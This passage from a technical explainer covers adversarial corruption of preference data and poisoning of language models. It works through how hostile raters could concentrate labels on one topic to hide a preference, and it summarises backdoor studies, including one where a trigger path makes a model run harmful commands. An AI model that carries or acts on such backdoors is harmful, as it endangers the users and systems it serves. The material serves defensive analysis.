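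The distance δ explains both columns. If quality is linear, a variation at distance δ can be worse by about δ, and an adversary has to shift the comparison by about δ to hide which direction is better. Regret without corruption and tolerance to corruption therefore grow together. Near the peak of a strongly concave function, a variation at distance δ is worse by only about δ², but an adversary trying to keep the learner far from the peak still has to hide a difference of about δ. RoSMID can therefore tolerate corruption of order T^(3/4) with regret of only √T on clean data. The general limit for unknown budgets doesn't apply here, because its proof needs a good option that the learner can overlook by rarely testing it. On a strongly concave function, nearby options reveal the direction of the best one.

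Cheng and colleagues leave open whether these upper bounds are the best possible under arbitrary corruption.

### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

An offline learner receives a log of paired conversations, each pair labeled with the one a user preferred. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) lets an adversary inspect the log and rewrite a fraction ε of the records, including the conversations themselves.

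A loss of order ε is unavoidable. Suppose the log contains only comparisons between A and B, and the better answer leads by 4ε. With the sigmoid link and small ε, the better answer wins about 1/2 + ε of the comparisons, so an adversary can make the split even by flipping a share ε of the labels. The log then looks the same whether A or B is better, and a learner that must choose one answer loses 2ε on average over the two cases, or 0.02 when ε = 1%.

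As with logged ratings, poor coverage makes this worse. If comparisons between A and B make up only 5% of the log, the adversary can use all its flips on them and hide a 70% preference. If they make up 2%, it can flip half of them and hide any preference.

The method of Mandal and colleagues first estimates the rewards. It repeatedly fits a model and sets aside the share ε of records that the model explains worst, so it needs ε as an input. It then looks for a policy that does well under every reward model still consistent with the data. The guarantee depends on what the log covers:

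- If the paired conversations differ in every direction of the feature space, the loss is of order ε^(1−o(1)), slightly worse than linear.
- If they cover only the directions that matter for a good policy, the loss is of order ε^(1/4). The method uses an existing robust learner that returns values with an error of order √ε, and estimating gradients from those values takes another square root.
- Under a different condition on how well the log covers the good policy's average features, a new learner returns the gradients directly, and the loss is of order √ε.

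*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends this to n agents with separate preferences. The loss is the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. With full coverage, the bound is of order n · ε^(1−o(1)). If the log covers only an equilibrium and every deviation by a single agent, the bound is n√ε. The methods that achieve these two bounds are computationally intractable, but a weaker equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their choices, allows the √ε rate in quasi-polynomial time.

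The table shows only the factor that depends on ε.

| Dependence on ε | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% | Matching lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε^(1−o(1)), full coverage | 0.086 | 0.002 | yes, nearly |
| √ε, partial coverage | 0.10 | 0.01 | none known |
| ε^(1/4), partial coverage | 0.32 | 0.10 | none known |

At 1% contamination, the nearly linear rate is hardly better than √ε, because the o(1) in its exponent adds a factor of e^√(ln(1/ε)), or 8.6. The factors omitted from these rates matter even more. With ten-turn conversations, d = 20 and the remaining constants set to 1, the √ε bound of Mandal and colleagues is below the largest possible loss only if ε is under 0.01%.

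Nika and colleagues point out that the known linear lower bounds hold under full coverage. It is an open question whether partial coverage forces a loss of order √ε or a better algorithm could reduce it to order ε.

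## Judging a training process with partly adversarial feedback

Suppose the help service trains a language model on 100,000 comparisons. In each, a rater reads a user's question and two answers and picks the better one. A coordinated group supplied 1,000 of the labels, or 1%, and wants the model to learn wrong answers. The damage this group can force depends on when it acts, how many labels it controls and which questions it can reach.

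### Which questions the hostile raters can reach

The hostile raters are a strong adversary because they see both answers before they vote. With a fixed log, however, whether they can choose which questions to label matters more. If the company assigns questions at random, about 1% of the labels on every topic are hostile. When honest raters prefer answer A with probability p, A's observed share is then at least 0.99p, so the hostile raters can keep A from getting a majority only if p is at most about 50.5%.

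If raters can skip questions, the hostile group can wait for one topic and put all 1,000 of its labels there. If its members always vote for B, they create an even split once they supply a share 1 − 1/(2p) of the topic's labels. The table leaves out sampling noise.

| Honest preference for A | Hostile share needed | Largest topic that 1,000 labels can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 9% | 11,000 comparisons |
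| 60% | 17% | 6,000 |
| 75% | 33% | 3,000 |
| 90% | 44% | 2,250 |
| 100% | 50% | 2,000 |

If 2,000 of the comparisons concern medication doses, the group can hide even a unanimous honest preference about doses. An intruder who edits stored labels can do somewhat more when 75% of the honest labels agree, because flipping 1,000 labels can hide that preference across 4,000 comparisons.

The company can run the same calculation on its own log. If 1,000 labels are hostile, an answer's lead is safe when it exceeds 1,000, because removing the hostile votes cannot then reverse it. A result of 6,000 to 4,000 is safe, but 1,400 to 600 isn't, because the honest votes could have been 400 to 600. If an intruder flips labels instead, the lead has to exceed 2,000, because each flip changes it by two.

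### How many labels are hostile

The 1% figure has to be estimated. Suppose an audit of 1,000 randomly chosen labels finds ten from coordinated accounts. If the true share were 1.7%, an audit would still find ten or fewer about 5% of the time, so it is more cautious to assume the group controls 1,700 labels than 1,000. With that many, it can hide a 75% preference in a topic of 5,100 comparisons.

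An audit counts only the hostile labels it detects. A rater who votes honestly on 49 topics and dishonestly on one looks much like an honest rater, so the company should treat the audit figure as a minimum.

### Choosing the bound

The right bound also depends on the model's decision task. To quantify the loss, suppose an answer that is better by x wins a fraction 1/2 + x of honest comparisons.

If the company decides each topic separately by majority, the group does the most damage by using its 1,000 labels to hide a unanimous preference on 2% of the questions. A wrong choice there loses 0.5 per question, or 0.01 averaged over all questions. The log looks the same whichever answer is better, so every learner loses at least half of this, 0.005, in one of the two cases.

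Suppose the model must use one of 50 answer styles for all questions, and each comparison pits two random styles against each other. Each style then appears in 4,000 comparisons. If 1,000 of the best style's comparisons get hostile labels, they can hide that it wins two-thirds of its honest comparisons. If the best style is equally likely to be any of the 50, the learner picks it with probability 1/50 and loses about 0.163 on every question, more than 30 times the 0.005 above. The factor d appears because the loss from one poorly sampled option now applies to all questions.

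If the learner picks which styles to compare during training, and the group can corrupt any 1,000 of the answers, the construction of Di and colleagues applies. When the best style wins 75% of its duels, regret reaches C(d − 2)/8 = 6,000 within 12,500 comparisons with probability at least 1/2. Regret over the whole run can't exceed 50,000. The matching upper bound is of order d√T + dC, or about 65,800 before constants and logarithms, which is above that maximum and so isn't useful here.

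When a learner commits to one answer based on a log of numerical ratings with d = 50 answers and ε = 1% contamination, the lower-bound argument of Zhang and colleagues gives a loss of dε/2 = 0.25 per turn, or 2.5 over a ten-turn conversation.

These results show that no method can guarantee finding the better answer from the comparisons alone on every topic with 2,000 comparisons, though good average performance is still possible. They also assume that nothing learned on one topic helps on another. If the model can infer the right medication doses from what it learned about other medical questions, fewer environments remain possible, and the loss may be smaller.

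It is unclear what d should be for a neural network. The theorems assume a known list of features, but a network learns its own, so neither the number of parameters nor the number of topics is a safe choice for d. If the company set d to 4,096, the size of some internal layer, dε would be 41, which is larger than any possible loss and so gives no information about this model.

### Worst cases and typical damage

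The company's data may be nothing like the worst instance behind a lower bound, and experiments show how widely the damage varies.

*Direct preference optimisation* trains a model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports that, in models that process images and text, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 2% of the pairs produced the attacker's intended response in 84% of targeted cases on one task and 98% on another. On a third task, swapping 5% produced it in only 64%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used the same method with 10% poisoned pairs, and the attack had limited success on new prompts. The models had learned to rank the poisoned answers higher, but this only partly carried over to the answers they generated.

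The theorems also concern average loss, which can stay small while the model fails badly in one place. In the example, a loss of 0.01 per question could mean slightly worse answers everywhere or a wrong answer to every question about medication. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and trained models with up to 4 billion parameters to operate a computer. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and a clean one averaged 58.3%. But when a request contained a certain kind of ordinary file path, the most effective attack made the finished model run a harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts.

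Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the average loss in a model's ability to predict clean text grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share, ε, with an exponent that varied with model size and training time. They also prove that if the training objective depends smoothly on ε around a well-defined optimum, the average loss generally grows with ε², which is 0.0001 at 1% contamination. Because these results describe an average, the company can't use them to determine whether a particular topic is safe.

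### Why 250 documents can be enough

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for larger models. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. In fine-tuning, the attack's success also changed little when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

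This is consistent with a loss proportional to ε, which would be about 22 times smaller for the largest model, because the trigger almost never occurs in ordinary text and so the backdoor adds almost nothing to the average loss at any size. Among documents that contain the trigger, the contaminated share is close to 100% however much clean text is in the rest of the data. The trigger is like a topic that only hostile raters have labelled. Adding clean text lowers ε, but it also makes that topic a smaller part of the data, which raises the relevant d, so the product of ε and d need not fall.

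Souly and colleagues tested only standard training against a few attacks, so their experiments also don't confirm a lower bound, which has to hold for every training method. Another method might withstand 250 poisoned documents, and another attack might succeed with fewer than 100.

Later experiments complicate the finding that only the number of documents matters. Souly and colleagues had not tested whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues tested for this survival, using clean data in all later stages. For a trigger made of rare characters, 0.1% poisoning gave a success rate of 20% in one run, where one success in 32 attempts again counted as a success. With 2,500 documents, ten times the earlier number, the rate was 1.4%.

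The effect of model size also differs between attacks. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models were more vulnerable. By contrast, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used fake public discussions to make models favour one of two named alternatives. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

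Clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 number sequences written by a model instructed to answer in German. Every prompt contained the name Michael, and no sequence contained German. The trained model never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary sequences whose prompts contained other names or none, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael. They attribute this to the clean examples of the same task, which teach the model to associate the behaviour with the name instead of the task.

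With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 30% poisoned data and vanished at 100%. A worst-case bound can't fall as ε grows, because an adversary can always corrupt less data than ε allows, but the damage from a particular kind of poison can rise or fall.

Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Rando and Tramèr that poisoning less than about 5% of preference data failed to create a backdoor that worked on every prompt. The group in the example controls only 1%, but that is little reassurance if the group has a narrower aim, since 2% was enough on two of the tasks in *DPOison-VL*.

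### Verified labels

The bounds assume that the learner can't tell which labels are corrupted. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a bandit learner that can verify some rewards by seeing their unaltered values. The paper's simplest method verifies every reward while it searches for the best action, then plays that action for the rest of the run and ignores all further feedback. It uses on the order of log T/Δ² checks for each inferior action. Its regret stays at the uncorrupted rate of log T/Δ per inferior action, even if the adversary alters every unverified reward. The paper also proves that no learner can keep regret of order log T if its number of checks grows more slowly than log T.

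If honest raters prefer A in 75% of comparisons, the majority of n verified labels is wrong with probability at most e^(−n/8), so 37 labels per topic bring the risk below 1%. Checking 50 topics would take 1,850 labels. If honest raters prefer A only 60% of the time, each topic would need 231 labels, or 11,550 in total. The company can skip any topic where the lead is already safe.

Rangi and colleagues prove that if the learner has a fixed number of checks B and the adversary has no limit, regret over T rounds with K actions is at least of order T√(K/B). For two actions, 1,000 checks and 100,000 rounds, the bound is about 4,500, multiplied by a constant they don't specify. Against a weak adversary with a budget of C, their algorithm's regret is roughly the smaller of C and T/√B, leaving out K and logarithms. With C = 1,000, the checks improve that guarantee only when B exceeds 10,000, a tenth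 of all rounds. They sketch a similar result for a strong adversary when the learner knows C, and leave open the case where it doesn't.

Verified labels also have to represent what honest users want. They protect only the topics the company thinks to check, which are unlikely to include a secret trigger.

Group relative policy optimisation can avoid outside labels by scoring a model's answers with fixed rules. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this leaves an attacker no preference labels to corrupt, provided the company controls the computers that generate the answers. The method works only for tasks that a rule can grade, such as code that has to pass a test. It also doesn't remove earlier poisoning, as the main backdoor of Hu and colleagues survived a final stage of this rule-scored training.

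### Several independent channels

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, consider an agent whose observed reward in each state may have any relation to the true one. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observations stay the same. The agent acts identically in both environments, so it cannot do well in both, because its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step.

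"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" describes a household robot that gets maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't tell from the rewards alone whether the readings are false in the shower or everywhere else.

Everitt and colleagues construct problems in which, even with at most two corrupt states, an agent that tries to infer the true rewards has nearly the largest possible regret. Learning becomes possible if the agent can observe the same state's reward from several places. If at most q of these places are corrupt, the agent needs either one that it knows to be safe or more than 2q in total, so that it can take a majority vote.

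The company could have three separate pools of raters label the same questions. If the hostile group has infiltrated only one pool, the other two outvote it, even if every rater in that pool is hostile. This requires either 300,000 labels instead of 100,000 or a third as many questions. Honest raters also disagree with each other, whereas the theorem assumes that uncorrupted observations match exactly, so each pool needs enough labels to make its majority reliable.

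The pools' errors must also be independent. If raters in all three prefer confident answers to correct ones, the vote will too. The theorem's bound on learning time is too large to be useful for planning. It is about 42 billion steps for an environment with ten states and two actions, where getting from any state to any other takes at most ten steps on average.

### A cap on each source

Suppose the 1,000 hostile labels come from 20 accounts that each submitted 50. If the company counts only one label per account on each topic, the group has at most 20 votes on any topic. It can then hide a 75% preference only in topics of up to 60 comparisons, instead of 3,000, and any lead above 20 votes is safe.

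The cap also discards honest expertise. If three pharmacists supplied most of the good labels on medication, they would keep only three votes between them. The theory of Halder and colleagues has a similar trade-off, with a cap τ on each example's influence. Suppose the error from discarding rare but honest signals is 1/τ, and the error from poisoned examples is ετ. At ε = 1%, both errors equal 0.1 when τ = 10. The average loss grows with the square of the error, so it is of order 0.01, which is ε, compared with ε² for smooth problems.

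A per-account cap also assumes that accounts are hard to get. A group with 1,000 accounts can get around the cap by casting one vote from each.

### A short list of candidates

When half or more of the labels on a topic are hostile, no method can find the right answer from the data alone. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that a learner can still return a short list that contains at least one accurate answer. If a fraction α of the data is honest, the list has on the order of 1/α entries in many problems, so about five when 80% of the data is hostile. Hostile data does limited harm if it resembles the honest data, and otherwise forms its own cluster, which adds an entry to the list.

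This requires the honest data to be reasonably concentrated. The error in estimating a mean is of order σ/√α, up to logarithmic factors, where σ bounds the spread of the honest data. At α = 0.2 this is about 2.2σ, ignoring constants, so even the best entry may be inaccurate.

A list of candidates is useless for a single comparison, because "A or B" already covers every possible answer. It helps when the learner is fitting something with many possible values, such as a model that scores answers on many features. The company then needs only a small number of verified labels to choose among the candidates. Suppose the accurate candidate predicts 75% of honest comparisons and the others predict 50%. By a standard concentration inequality, 192 verified labels are enough to identify the accurate one among five candidates with 99% probability, and 295 are enough for 100 candidates.

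### Claims that cannot be true

Putting numbers into a claimed guarantee often shows whether it is possible. Suppose a paper claims that its algorithm, without knowing the corruption budget C, keeps regret on numerical ratings to at most √T + C against a strong adversary. For T = 100,000, the claim allows a regret of 316 without corruption. By the two-answer theorem of Bogunovic and colleagues, an adversary with a budget of twice that, 632, can then force a regret of at least (100,000 − 8 × 316)/8, or about 12,200. The claim is false because it allows only 316 + 632 = 948 at that budget.

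The constants in a claimed bound determine how large T must be before the contradiction appears. For 5√T + 5C, the same calculation gives a contradiction only above about 230,000 rounds. A claim in O-notation covers all large T, so it fails whatever its constants. Wang and colleagues also rule out guarantees of the form C^α plus a power of log T, for every fixed α. Before rejecting a paper on these grounds, a reader should check that it means a strong adversary and true rewards, because √T + C is possible against a weak adversary. Regret linear in an unknown C can also be possible when contexts vary enough to test every action.

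Several other claims should prompt a closer look:

- The regret on true rewards doesn't depend on C at all. With a budget of 1,000, the two-arm proof already forces a loss of 500.
- The method finds the right answer when half the data or more is hostile, with no trusted labels and no restriction on what the hostile data can look like.
- The method recovers the honest preference on every topic at 1% contamination, with no minimum topic size. The table of topic sizes gives counterexamples.
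- The loss from a fixed log is at most a constant times ε, with no mention of coverage or the number of features.
- The evidence comes from random label noise. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that work on noisy preference data typically assumes random corruption instead of an attacker who picks which comparisons to corrupt. Flipping a random 1% of labels turns a 75% preference into 74.5%, while 1,000 well-placed labels erase it on a topic of 3,000.
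- The developers trained a model on the suspicious examples alone and saw no harm. The 5,000 number sequences of Clarke and colleagues would have passed that test.
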